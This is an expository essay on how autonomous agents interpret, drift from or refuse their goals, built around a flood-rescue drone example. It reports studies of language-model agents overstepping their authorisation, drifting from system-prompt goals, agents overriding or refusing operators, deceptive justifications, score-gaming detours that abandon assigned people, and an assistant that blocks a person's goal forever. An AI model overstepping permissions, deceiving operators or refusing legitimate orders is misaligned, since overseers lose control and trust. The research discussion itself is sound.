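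An agent that can drop goals may also drop them by mistake. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the people have left C. If they are still there, a quick pass over the district fails to show anyone 30% of the time, because they are indoors. After a pass that shows nobody, the probability that they have left is:

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 27%

If an agent took the empty streets as proof that everyone had left, then almost three times in four it would abandon people who were still there. A fanatically committed agent would at least have finished the survey. The designers have to decide how sure the agent must be before it gives up a goal, and simple checks, such as a second pass or a message to the coordinator, would make that decision easier.

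### Looking for obstacles before the mission

Designers can also search for such events in advance. In *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2000), van Lamsweerde and Letier start from the observation that first drafts of goals are usually too ideal. An obstacle is a circumstance that is possible and that prevents a goal from being achieved. With Dom for the known facts about the domain, O is an obstacle to goal G if:

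1. {O, Dom} ⊨ ¬G, so that G fails whenever O occurs.
2. {O, Dom} ⊭ false, so that O is consistent with the known facts.

An obstacle is thus the special case of a boundary condition in which there is only one goal. The conflict in the mine required two rules, but an obstacle can make a single goal fail.

One of their examples, based on a real aircraft incident, has the same structure as the district D case. The goal is for reverse thrust, which slows a plane after landing, to be available whenever the plane is moving on the runway. To achieve this, the designers assumed that the wheels turn whenever the plane is moving on the runway, and required the software to enable reverse thrust whenever the wheels are turning. On a wet runway the plane can aquaplane, moving while its wheels stand still. The software then meets its requirement, but the pilot has no reverse thrust.

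The flood mission rests on a similar split. The goal is to find everyone cut off by the water. The assumption is that they are all in A, B or C, and the requirement is that the agent surveys A, B and C. A simplified version of van Lamsweerde and Letier's method would examine the assumption like this:

1. Negate it. At some point, a person cut off by the water is outside A, B and C.
2. List what must be true for the assumption to hold. People were at home when the flood came, they have stayed in their district, and the coordinator's list includes every flooded district.
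3. Negate each item. People were away from home, they have moved, or the list is incomplete.
4. Check that each result is possible, and break it down further if it is too vague to act on.

The second of these obstacles covers the move to the school. A shorter checklist in the same paper might also have revealed it. For anything an agent has to monitor, the checklist covers the possibility that the information is unavailable, late or wrong. Information can be wrong because it is out of date, as the coordinator's belief about who was in C was before the drone got there.

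Van Lamsweerde and Letier also define a list of obstacles as complete if the domain description guarantees the goal when none of them occurs, or {¬O₁, …, ¬Oₙ, Dom} ⊨ G. Completeness is therefore relative to what is known about the domain. In the runway example, three obstacles are complete if the domain description includes the rule that wheels turn whenever they are out, unblocked and not aquaplaning. If some fourth cause can stop the wheels from turning, the rule is wrong and the list is missing an obstacle, but it still meets the definition. The method can find circumstances that nobody had considered, provided someone knows the facts that lead to them.

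After finding an obstacle, the designers still have to choose how to handle it. The paper's strategies include preventing the obstacle, weakening the goal, giving the task to a different agent, and tolerating the obstacle while limiting its effects. The coordinator could ask residents to stay where they are, but that would be dangerous in rising water. The police could report where people have gone, if they know. Or the agent could search likely shelters whenever it finds a district empty. With 50 units left after C, the drone could use 35 to check the school in D, but it would not have enough left for a second shelter that also needed 35. The designers would have to give it a larger reserve or tell it which building to try first.

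## The limits of fixing only the top-level goal

The simplest way to bound the flood agent is to lock the coordinator's statement of intent and leave everything below it to the agent. This solves a real problem, but the statement's faults remain, and an agent can still defeat the mission's purpose without changing the statement.

### What the lock achieves

An agent that could edit its top-level goal could make almost any behaviour look successful. Suppose a drone abandons its survey to film the rescue boats. If the agent may rewrite the mission as "observe the rescue", its subgoals, plan and final checks will all be consistent. Locking the mission statement lets an auditor trace each subgoal back to it. The drone's route serves the survey of B, which serves the end state, but filming the boats serves nothing in the statement, so the auditor can identify it as a departure from the mission.

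*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Among other things, this requires the goals of a system's parts to align with its higher-level goals. A locked mission gives the coordinator a stable reference to compare the parts' goals with.

For an agent built on a language model, it matters where designers store the mission. The agent works from a running record of its instructions and actions, and many systems replace the older parts with a summary when the record grows too long. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether rules survive this replacement. Seven models received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, did a long stretch of ordinary work, and then received a request that would break the rule. The models never broke it while the full record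 was in view, but they broke it in 30% of runs after a summary replaced the older parts.

In a smaller test, Chen put the same rules in different places. Summarising caused no extra violations when the rules were in the system message, which holds the agent's standing instructions and which the software did not summarise. It raised violations by 50 percentage points when the rules were in an ordinary user instruction and by 45 points when they were in the agent's memory. A mission statement is therefore much safer in a place that the software does not summarise than in text that the agent only read at the start.

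Designers can also keep the current plan outside the model. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) describes a system in which a language model suggests goals and actions in puzzle games, while conventional code decides what to accept and stores the plan. In one game, the agent never abandoned its plan while the code stored it. Without the store, the agent departed on essentially every step from the plan it would otherwise have had, in both of the runs where Arjmandi could measure this. However, none of the project's 52 runs completed a level. Even when the code kept the agent to its plans, the plans were not good enough to solve the puzzles.

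### How the purpose gets lost under a locked goal

Locking the top-level goal preserves the symbols that express the mission, but not what their writer meant. Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014), in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, distinguish a commander's explicit intent, the wording of the statement, from the implicit intent, which includes the expectations and constraints behind it. Two commanders could issue identical statements and mean very different things.

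An encoded mission's goal can change meaning even when designers lock it. They may lock the goal surveyed(B), but another part of the software decides when surveyed(B) becomes true. If an update changes that test from "every street photographed" to "route completed", the agent can satisfy the locked goal without photographing every street. Designers can lock the test too, and probably should, but "every street photographed" is still only their interpretation of what the coordinator wanted.

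Even with the test fixed, many sets of subgoals satisfy the same mission. Suppose the survey drone can visit districts A, B and C in any order and has enough charge to fly over each at either high or low altitude. That gives 3! × 2³ = 48 plans, all of which reach the end state. If only low passes show who is on the roofs, 6 of the 48 plans give the coordinator that information for all three districts. An auditor who checks whether each subgoal serves the stated mission would approve all 48.

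Language-model agents often take actions that their users would probably object to. For *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 648 tasks, each designed to have an adequate permitted route and a tempting shortcut that oversteps the agent's authority. In one task, a user asks for a follow-up email. The contact record provided is enough to write it, but an agent might also search private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. Of the 13 models tested, the six that completed at least 90% of their runs overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92%, but only 40% of its runs both succeeded and stayed within bounds.

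The shortcuts were seldom necessary, since at least one run succeeded without overstepping on 86% of the tasks that Cao and colleagues analysed. They designed the tasks to tempt agents into overstepping, so the rates do not show how often agents do so in ordinary use. Human reviewers checked 20 tasks and found that only 70% could be completed by the permitted route, so faulty tasks may explain some of the overstepping. Still, the user's goal stayed the same throughout, and checking only the finished email would not have revealed how the agent obtained its material.

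Each refinement also adds a chance of losing the point. In the flood mission, someone turns "help" into a survey, a designer turns the survey into a test, the agent turns the test into a flight plan, and the agent then decides which observations count as a problem. Suppose each of these four refinements keeps the coordinator's point with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The probability that all four do is:

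0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

About one mission in three therefore loses the point, although every step is 90% reliable. The loss grows quickly with the number of refinements:

| Reliability of each step | 2 refinements | 4 refinements | 8 refinements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

The reliabilities are illustrative, and real failures may not be independent. If the four failures never coincided, they would spoil 4 × 10% = 40% of missions, so overall reliability would be 0.6. If they always coincided, perhaps because one misreading of "help" affected every step, overall reliability would be 0.9.

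Later steps can also correct mistakes made in earlier ones. For example, the agent might fly lower after noticing that its photographs show no people. If such checks corrected half of the mistakes at each step, each step would be 95% reliable and all four would preserve the purpose about 81% of the time. But the checks have to compare the result with the purpose, because comparing it with the locked statement would miss any mistake whose outcome is still in S, the set of outcomes that satisfy the statement.

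Locking a goal also prevents the agent from correcting it when it is wrong. If the people in district C move to a school in district D, the lock that stops the agent from neglecting C also stops it from replacing C with D. Chin and colleagues count the inability to change a goal among the ways people lose control, so the coordinator should be able to change the goal statement even though the agent cannot. This works while the drones are in radio range. An underwater vehicle out of contact for weeks would pursue the wrong goal until it surfaced, and it would do so more reliably the better it resisted distraction.

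### What a proof about the software covers

Formal methods can make some of the lower levels far more reliable than 0.9. The Situated Decision Process, which Aha's research group developed to manage a team of autonomous vehicles, uses them for the vehicles' own controllers. Commands reach a vehicle in three stages:

1. An operator sends goals to a mission manager, which selects one and chooses a plan for it, following the goal lifecycle.
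2. A coordination manager interprets the resulting schedule and passes commands to a team executive, which assigns them to individual vehicles.
3. Each vehicle feeds its command to a finite-state automaton, a controller with a fixed set of modes and rules for switching between them.

Software generates this controller from a specification in linear temporal logic, using a procedure that guarantees that the controller satisfies the specification. The specification has the form:

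φₑ → φₛ

Here φₑ describes how the environment may behave and φₛ describes how the vehicle must behave in response. Each consists of an initial state, safety constraints on how the state may change, and conditions that must hold infinitely often. A template also limits each behaviour to certain regions. Before a vehicle follows a command, the controller checks conditions such as whether it has enough fuel. If a check fails, the vehicle switches to a contingency behaviour such as landing or returning to refuel.

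The guarantee is valuable because a controller whose specification confines the survey behaviour to district B will not start that behaviour anywhere else, whatever the mission manager intends. But the proof shows only that the controller meets its specification. If φₛ requires only that the drone carry out its survey behaviour over B, a flight at 120 metres satisfies it, even though the photographs from that height do not show who is on the roofs.

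Because the formula is an implication, the guarantee also depends on φₑ being true. If φₑ includes the assumption that the landing pad stays above water and the flood covers the pad, the whole formula is true whatever the drone does, so the proof gives no assurance about its behaviour. The propositions also describe the environment as the vehicle senses it, so a drone with a faulty charge sensor could satisfy its specification until the battery ran out in mid-air.

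The mission manager works between the mission and the controller, choosing which goals to pursue and which plans to use. Neither locking the mission nor proving the controller correct guarantees that these choices serve the coordinator's purpose.

### How army officers interpreted a fixed intent

People face the same gap when they act on a superior's intent, and there is some direct evidence from the US Army of how they manage. *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* (Shattuck, *Military Review*, 2000) reports a study of four active-duty battalions: two armour, one mechanised infantry and one ground cavalry squadron.

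Each battalion commander received a brigade order, based on a real training-centre scenario, to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack. The commanders and their staffs had a week to write battalion orders, including a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders and brief them back to the battalion commander.

An investigator then wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, the companies could not complete their specific missions but could still achieve the battalion commander's larger objectives. In the other, they had completed their missions fairly easily and had to decide what to do next. According to Shattuck, the battalion commander's statement of intent contained enough information to guide the company commanders in both situations. Each battalion commander described the response they expected, then judged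 whether the company commanders' actual responses matched it. Sixteen company commanders responded to two reports each, which produced 32 episodes.

| What counts as a match | Episodes | Share of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Every response that the battalion commander judged a match | 17 | 53% |
| The same, without 3 coincidental matches | 14 | 44% |
| The same, also without 3 loose matches | 11 | 34% |

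In the coincidental matches, the company commander misinterpreted the available information but happened to choose the expected response. In the loose matches, the response differed substantially from the expected one, but the battalion commander accepted it because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines".

The first row corresponds to the intended outcomes, since it counts everything the battalion commander was willing to accept. The last row better measures how often a company commander understood the intent and acted on it as expected. It is probably also a better guide to new situations, where a lucky misreading is unlikely to help again.

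Successful company commanders began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the procedures and the statement of intent in the battalion order, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. Unsuccessful ones generally did not refer to the statement of intent. Their other failings varied:

- One planned to reposition the company when there was no time to do so, which would have exposed its flank to attack.
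- A few would not act without more information.
- Some received information about enemy units but did not take it into account.
- Some kept to their assigned mission when an unexpected event nearby threatened the larger operation.
- In some cases, the battalion and company commanders disagreed about the meaning of a doctrinal term such as "delay".

How long company commanders had served under their battalion commander made no clear difference, although the time ranged from a week to 21 months.

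The study is small. Treating its 32 episodes as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 69% for the 53%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each officer responded twice and four officers worked from each battalion order. The investigator also chose situations in which the original plan no longer specified what the officers should do, so the results do not show how often officers misread intent in ordinary operations. No battle followed, so the study also does not show what effects the mismatches would have had.

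Some of these failures should be easier to prevent in software. Designers can make an agent check the statement before every decision, which the unsuccessful officers generally did not do, and can rehearse it in thousands of situations instead of two. Other failures may be harder to prevent. The officers disagreed about ordinary military terms despite sharing a doctrine and years of training, and a planner has only the definitions in its domain file. Some officers stuck to their assigned mission while the larger operation was in danger, much as an agent would if its goal were locked and had become wrong.

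The officers had no authority to change the statement, which Shattuck judged sufficient, yet about half of their responses differed from what its author expected. This is good evidence against assuming that an adequate fixed statement is enough, although the 53% and 34% figures should not be applied to machines.

### When language models drift from a fixed goal

A conventional planner works from the same encoded goal each time it plans. A language model takes its goal from text, along with everything else it has read during the task, so the goal's influence can weaken even if its wording stays the same. Researchers call this departure from the original goal "goal drift", and *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) associates it with longer tasks. Drift is a different problem from divergence because an agent that drifts fails to meet its stated objective. Designers who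 fix the wording of a goal may still wrongly assume that they have fixed what the agent will pursue.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, another name for the standing instructions, set one goal, such as making a profit. Emails and news articles then pressed the agent towards another, such as cutting carbon emissions, without ever instructing it to change. To measure drift, the researchers compared runs with and without this pressure:

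drift = max(0, b − e)

Here b is the share of the available budget that the agent invested in line with its goal when it was not under pressure, and e is the share when it was. An agent whose share fell from 80% to 60% would score 0.2.

The experiment used four models, all released in 2024, with 20 random seeds each. When the prompt stated only that the goal was profit, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. At 0.93, an agent put no more than 7% of its budget into the stocks that served its goal. Drift fell significantly in every model when the prompt added that profit was the only goal and that the agent should ignore emissions completely.

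That stronger wording worked less well when the agent had to switch goals. In a second test, the agent pursued profit temporarily, as a step towards its real goal of cutting emissions, and then had to switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of the temporary goal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted after 64. Agents that drifted kept pursuing profit after they no longer had a reason to, even though the instructions specified when to stop. Agents tended to do worse at selling the stocks they already held than at choosing new ones.

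Newer models resist this pressure better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the investment test, and every model except GPT-4o mini kept to its goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. But when the newer models took over a fund from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, several continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 kept to the goal consistently across versions of this test. A drone agent that takes over a half-finished mission could likewise pick up the earlier agent's mistakes from its log.

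Low drift is not always a good result. In another of Menon and colleagues' tests, an agent orders the queue in a hospital emergency department, with the fixed goal of putting insured patients first. Messages from the administration and the deaths of critical patients put pressure on it to treat the sickest first, and every step in that direction counts as drift. The researchers chose this goal to create a conflict, and most of the newer models stuck to it. If a hospital had written such a rule by mistake, an agent with a perfect drift score would apply it to every patient.

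A model's own values also affect how reliably it follows an instruction. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents a rule in the system prompt and 12 programming requests, with ten runs for each condition. One rule told the agent to favour speed over security by reusing an earlier login check. When the code comments included arguments for more security, GPT-5 mini broke this rule increasingly often, and by the ninth request it did so in every run. The other two models rarely broke it.

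In the study, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 generally followed rules that favoured security or privacy much better than rules that opposed them. Rules with similar wording in the same protected place can therefore be followed or broken depending on what they require. The study covered only three pairs of values, in small codebases, so it does not show how widely this pattern applies.

An audit can also miss drift. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave models a policy file with three formatting rules that required something in every response and five that prohibited something, then had them work through a long debugging session. Between turns 5 and 16, Mistral Large 3's compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73% to 33%, yet it included a required incident number every time. Three of the four models with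 detailed data showed this pattern, but Gemma 4 31B did not.

Formatting rules are only a stand-in for safety rules, and Gamage notes that nobody has yet tested whether safety rules fade at the same rate. But the flood agent's checks are mostly of the kind that kept passing. They confirm that the surveys are complete and the drones are back, but they would not show that the agent had stopped following a ban on drowning out the residents' radios.

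Testing before deployment cannot fully settle the matter either. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, including that the system's objective stays stable. They argue that AI agents weaken all eight, so a good test result no longer justifies the same confidence about behaviour in the field. They think testers with mature methods could still support narrower claims, such as those about a mission with tightly bounded conditions. They also want operators to keep monitoring for goal drift after deployment.

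### Whether a better statement would be enough

Supporters of a locked mission can reply that all this shows only that the top-level goal must be stated better. The drift experiments partly support them. Arike and colleagues reduced drift by adding a few sentences. Menon and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini followed its goal perfectly when the prompt made clear that it had to use its entire budget, including the stocks it already held, but less well when the prompt left this out.

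Ryan's *Initiative and Intent*, a monograph from the US Army's School of Advanced Military Studies, offers a way to write such a statement. Ryan argues that debates about commander's intent concentrate on what the statement should contain, when they should start from what subordinates need to know to act without orders. Ryan also separates intent, the overall aim of an operation, from intentions, the plan for achieving it. The flood statement's key tasks and end state describe the plan in some detail, but its only description of the aim is the word "help".

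Better wording helps most when the purpose is vague, as when "prevent as many deaths as possible" replaces "help", but later refinements can still lose that purpose. If better wording made the first of the four refinements perfect and left the others at 0.9, the chance of preserving the purpose would rise only from 0.66 to 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. If the agent also used the clearer purpose to check its later choices, and every step reached 0.95, the chance would be 0.81. Shattuck's successful commanders returned to the intent in much this way when their plans no longer fitted.

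When key tasks conflict, stating the purpose of each helps the agent choose what to give up, but does not remove the conflict. The choice may also depend on facts the agent cannot observe from its position. Ryan, citing the management writer Peter Senge, warns that local decision-makers often overlook how their actions affect others. In the flood mission, those affected could include other users of the relay.

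Omissions are the hardest problem to fix by rewording the goal. The purpose "find everyone cut off by the water", with a matching end state, would have covered the move to district D but not the residents' handheld radios, which the coordinator did not know about. Shattuck also points out that subordinates need the statement of intent mainly when events have departed from the plan, and by then the circumstances in which the commander wrote it have changed as well.

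## Standing directives and the ability to refuse

Designers can add protection without rewording the mission statement. They can give the agent directives, which are standing rules that outrank its tasks, or let it refuse a task that it judges harmful or pointless. Directives depend on the designers foreseeing a problem, whereas an agent that can refuse has to notice the problem during the mission.

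### How R-HTN applies directives

*R-HTN*, by Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, describes a planning algorithm of the same name. HTN stands for hierarchical task network, a form of planning in which the agent breaks a task into simpler ones until only single actions remain. A method is a rule for breaking down one task. If a drone's destination is several cells above it on a grid, one method replaces "reach the destination" with "move up one cell" followed by "reach the destination" again. When the drone is next to its destination, another method replaces the task with a single move.

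A directive δ is a true-or-false test on a state. It returns "true" when the state breaks the rule, for example because a drone is inside a red zone, an area it must avoid. A violation is immediate if the current state s breaks the rule, and projected if a predicted state does:

δ(s) = True (immediate)

δ(πₙ(s)) = True (projected)

Here πₙ(s) is the state that the agent expects after its next n actions. The algorithm looks one action ahead, so n is 1. Before each action, it works like this:

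1. It tests the current state against every directive. If the state violates one, a repair procedure changes the list of tasks. Designers have to write this procedure for each domain.
2. If the current state passes, the algorithm predicts the result of the next action and tests that state in the same way.
3. If a repair has changed the task list, the algorithm plans again from the new list. Otherwise the agent carries out the action and observes what happens.

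In a small constructed example, a drone is in column 3, row 1 of a grid, counting rows from the top, and its destination is column 2, row 4. A red zone covers columns 3 and 4 in rows 2 and 3. The drone's next planned move is down, into the zone, so the algorithm finds a projected violation. The repair procedure for this kind of grid picks the move that avoids a violation and ends closest to the destination, counting horizontal and vertical steps.

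| Move | New cell | Red zone? | Steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | (3, 2) | Yes | 3 |
| Left | (2, 1) | No | 3 |
| Right | (4, 1) | No | 5 |
| Up | (3, 0) | No | 5 |

The procedure replaces "down" with "left". From (2, 1), the drone plans again and flies down three cells to its destination. The whole trip takes four moves, the same number as the shortest route through the zone.

A repair that looks only one move ahead can also fail. If the destination were (3, 4), directly behind the zone, moving left, right or up would each leave the drone four steps away, so the distance rule would give no reason to choose between them. If the drone went up, its next plan might bring it back down, and it could repeat these two moves until it ran out of energy.

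### What directives gained and cost in tests

The study compared three agents. The Compliant agent ignores directives. The Nonadaptive agent stops when it meets a violation and waits for a new command. The Adaptive agent repairs its task list and continues.

In the first test domain, five drones flew to assigned destinations on a 20 × 20 grid with ten red zones. The zones moved at random, with a probability between 0 and 50% at each time step. The researchers ran 100 episodes for each agent at each probability.

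| Average per episode | Compliant | Nonadaptive | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destinations reached, out of 5 | 2 to 3 | 2 to 2.5 | 4 to 4.5 |
| Violations | 4 to 6 | 0 | 0 |

The scoring explains much of the Compliant agent's poor result. Each drone had an allowance of 38 points. An ordinary move used 1 point, but a move into, within or out of a red zone used 20. Two such moves exhausted the allowance, so a drone that entered a zone was usually stranded unless the zone moved away.

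The second domain replaced the red zones with monsters and the drones with a game character sent to collect gold. The character and a monster fought to the death on equal terms. The Compliant character died in more than half of the episodes. The Adaptive character never died and collected the most gold, although it gave up on any gold under a monster. The Nonadaptive character also never died, but it collected about as little gold as the Compliant one.

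In both domains, breaking the rule also ruined the agent's chances of completing its task. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, separated the two effects. It simulated a rescue vehicle that had to reach an assigned person before a deadline, on a grid with five hazard zones, and tested each agent on 1,000 random maps. When each hazard cell added five units of time, an agent that avoided hazards completed 81% of its assigned rescues, compared with 73% for one that ignored them. When hazards added no time, the agent that ignored them completed every rescue, while the one that avoided them still completed only 81%. If the danger behind a rule has passed, an agent that keeps obeying it may therefore fail to reach people it could have saved.

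### Which faults directives catch

Directives work best against omissions that somebody foresaw. A directive, like a dont-disturb constraint, could keep the residents' radio channel clear, but only if the designers knew about the radios.

A directive does little to help when an agent misreads the purpose of its mission. A drone that visits districts A and C when the coordinator meant B breaks no rule about red zones or radios. An Adaptive agent would choose a safe route but still visit the wrong districts.

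Directives can settle a foreseen conflict between key tasks, but they can also create new ones. Suppose one directive forbids flying through a storm and another requires the drone to keep 30 units of energy in reserve. If a storm blocks the direct route home and the detour would use up the reserve, the drone cannot obey both. When a state violates several directives, R-HTN chooses arbitrarily which one to repair. The researchers also mention a drone that must cross a red zone to avoid a crash. They leave the ranking of directives to future work.

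### Agents that may refuse

*The AI Rebellion* (Aha and Coman, 2017) defines rebel agents as AI agents that can object to or reject goals and courses of action that others assign to them. They may also challenge other agents' behaviour. They normally cooperate, and rebel only under certain conditions. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Collins, 2026) quotes an earlier definition that required a conflict with the agent's own motivation. Collins prefers the term "non-compliance" for the refusal of an explicit command, whatever the reason.

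Dannenhauer, Floyd and colleagues, in *Explaining Rebel Behavior in Goal Reasoning Agents*, list six grounds for refusal. The flood examples beside them are constructed.

| Ground | Example in the flood mission |
|---|---|
| The agent has information that the operator lacks | The drone sees that everyone has left district C |
| Several people give the agent competing goals | A boat crew asks the survey drone to carry a rope |
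| The goal conflicts with the agent's ethics | Someone orders the drone to ram a looter |
| The agent cannot achieve the goal | The drone has too little energy to reach C |
| The goal breaks a wider constraint on the task | The order would take the drone outside its permitted area |
| The plan becomes unsafe | A tight deadline would require the drone to fly too fast between buildings |

According to Aha and Coman, rebellion usually arises from some difference in information. Dannenhauer and colleagues give the example of a robot helping a person carry a box through a warehouse. The robot sees an obstacle behind the person, so it stops and warns them, even though its goal is to move the box.

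An agent may need to look beyond the immediate command to find a reason to object. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, sets out a five-step model for this. The agent needs standing objectives, such as keeping a person safe, and must interpret the current instruction. It infers the person's plan, then checks it against the instruction's aim and the standing objectives. If it finds a conflict, it can propose another plan, ask for clarification or override the command. For example, a guide robot might find that the next turn is safe but the route leads to a crossing its handler cannot manage. It can then suggest a different route before they get there.

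This kind of check could catch an unforeseen omission. A flood agent that knew the surveys were meant to find people could object to photographing an empty district. If it knew only the written end state, it would find no conflict and continue the survey. The check also fails if the agent has misread the purpose. An agent that takes "help" to mean "reach the most people" will find its flight to A and C consistent with its orders.

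### Orders with wanted and unwanted effects

Refusal is harder to judge when an order would do both good and harm. Boggs, Dannenhauer and colleagues (2018), in *The Ideal Rebellion*, simulated drones that sprayed invasive plants with herbicide. The spray also killed endangered plants nearby. Five drones and one operator worked on a 10 × 10 grid, and the researchers varied how densely the plants grew and how many were endangered.

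When a drone detected that an order would harm an endangered plant, it objected, gave its reason and suggested other targets if it could find any. The operator then either accepted the objection or insisted. If the operator insisted, the drone made the final decision to comply or refuse. Both the operator's and the drone's choices were random. The researchers set the probability that the operator would insist and the probability that the drone would then comply at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%.

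More refusals saved endangered plants and left more invasive ones alive. Moving the operator from never insisting to always insisting changed the shares of invasive plants removed and endangered plants surviving by about 60 percentage points each. Varying the drones' willingness to give in changed them by only about 20 points. Boggs and colleagues point out that this willingness matters only after an operator has insisted. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the operator's insistence also matters only if the drone gives in. In a single dispute, the probability that the drone sprays is the probability that the operator insists multiplied by the probability that the drone gives in, so the two should have equal effects.

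Whether refusal helped depended on how the researchers scored the mission. Drones that refused did better when saving endangered plants counted twice as much as removing invasive ones, and worse when removal counted twice as much. With equal weights, refusing made no difference. The drones could protect something the operator's order omitted, but they could not learn from the experiment how much it mattered. Being able to refuse likewise won't help a flood agent determine whether the coordinator values a clear radio channel more than a stronger relay.

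### Refusing after a broken expectation

*Rebel Agents That Adapt to Goal Expectation Failures* (Mohammad, Cox and Molineaux, 2020) replaced the random choices with a rule based on the agent's own goals. The agent expects achieved goals to stay achieved. If it finds that one of its actions has undone a goal, it starts checking its remaining goals. It then drops any goal whose plan would undo another goal it has achieved, and informs the human operator.

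They used the same plant-protection task, but gave the agent explicit goals to remove every invasive plant and preserve every native one. Their worked example has two invasive plants and three native ones, so the agent has five goals. It sprays the first invasive plant and accidentally kills a native one. It then predicts that spraying the second would kill the other two native plants, so it refuses. It achieves three goals, while an agent that always sprays achieves only two.

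Across 2,000 random scenarios on a 6 × 6 grid, with 1 to 20 goals each, the agent that could refuse achieved a larger share of its goals than the agent that could not. The measure favours refusal because it counts every goal equally. Spraying an invasive plant next to a native plant gains one goal and loses at least one, so it can raise the score only if the same spray removes several invasive plants. If the invasive plant threatened a whole valley, refusing to spray it to save one native plant could still be a mistake.

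The rule can catch conflicts between key tasks, but only after the agent has accidentally undone one of them, and the agent may then choose badly. Suppose only one flood drone still works. It leaves the bridge to survey district A and finds that it has undone the goal of keeping the relay up at all times. Because the relay has already failed, surveying B and C would not undo anything else, so the rule gives the drone no reason to stop. It surveys all three districts, but the rescue boats receive none of the results.

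The rule also cannot catch a misread purpose or something left out of the agent's goals. It protects a native plant only because the plant's survival is a goal. Mohammad and colleagues also proposed that agents learn from broken expectations when their model of an action is wrong, but they did not test this. Such learning could teach a drone that its spray spreads further than its model predicted, but it would not teach the drone to value a plant whose survival is not one of its goals.

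### When the agent's own judgement is wrong

An agent that can refuse orders may refuse a good one because it has misread the situation or the order's purpose. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) showed that when people give imperfect orders, a robot that infers their preferences can always do better than one that obeys literally. But its performance falls if its model of what they care about is wrong. The paper suggests that robots should decide intelligently when to obey, while erring on the side of obedience.

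The flood figures show how sure an agent might need to be. Suppose the coordinator orders the drone to district B, where it can avert 3.0 expected deaths if the six people are still there. The drone suspects that they have left and considers going to A and C instead, where it would avert 0.9. If B is empty, refusing gains 0.9. If B is not empty, refusing costs 3.0 − 0.9 = 2.1. Let q be the probability that B is empty. Refusal is better on average only if:

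0.9q > 2.1(1 − q), or q > 70%

An overconfident or deceived agent could pass this threshold by mistake. Mirsky warns that someone might exploit an agent's ability to disobey to get around its safeguards. A false report that B was empty could keep the drone away from the people there.

The rescue simulation in *Moral Rebel Agents* gives some evidence for this worry. One agent avoided hazards but could leave its assigned person to pick up someone else nearby if that raised a score. The score added 50 points for each person on board and subtracted 1 for each unit of time, so picking up someone four cells away gained 50 − 4 = 46 points. A death subtracted 100 points, but the agent calculated the score only for the moment of pick-up, so it did not count the assigned person's death if the deadline passed later.

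With no time penalty for hazards, this agent completed only 51% of its assigned rescues, compared with 81% for an agent that never made such detours. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues then limited the agent to one detour per mission, and only if it could still reach the assigned person in time. Its completion rate returned to 81%, and it rescued an average of 1.54 people per mission, up from 1.36, so abandoning assigned people had not saved more people overall.

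The same check could help a flood agent that has a reason to look for the people who moved from district C to the school in D. The drone has enough energy to visit the school and still complete the mission as written. But the check assumes that the assigned task is worth completing. If the drone had too little energy for both, the check would make it photograph the empty streets of C and skip the school.

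Supporters of rebel agents expect them to explain themselves. Dannenhauer and colleagues describe a delivery drone that takes a longer route because it considers flying over water dangerous. The operator doesn't know about this preference, so the detour looks like a fault until the drone explains it. In the flood mission, "I went to A and C because more people live there" would immediately show how the agent had interpreted "help", but if the coordinator heard it only after the drone had landed, it would be too late for the people in B. An explanation may also be misleading. *AI Rebel Agents* (Coman and Aha, 2018) discusses agents that can produce narratives to justify their rebellion "either sincerely or deceptively".

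Negotiation allows the operator to correct a misreading before the agent acts. The drones in Boggs and colleagues' experiment negotiated but had the final say, so an operator could explain the mistake and still be overruled. Mirsky argues that human designers should keep ultimate control, including over the thresholds at which an agent may act on its own. Letting the operator override a refusal would also protect the mission from the agent's mistakes, but it would again expose the mission to the operator's mistakes. In the plant simulation, endangered plants died in greater numbers when the operator insisted more often.

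An agent can also stop and wait for orders, as the Nonadaptive agent does. This is the simplest response to build, because the agent doesn't need to find a better plan. But the Nonadaptive drones reached only about half of their destinations. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models a more extreme case, in which a person proposes actions and an assistant can block them. The assistant earns a reward for blocking harmful actions but none for reaching the person's goal. It may therefore prefer a "safety trap", a set of situations in which it can prevent harm forever while the person never reaches the goal.

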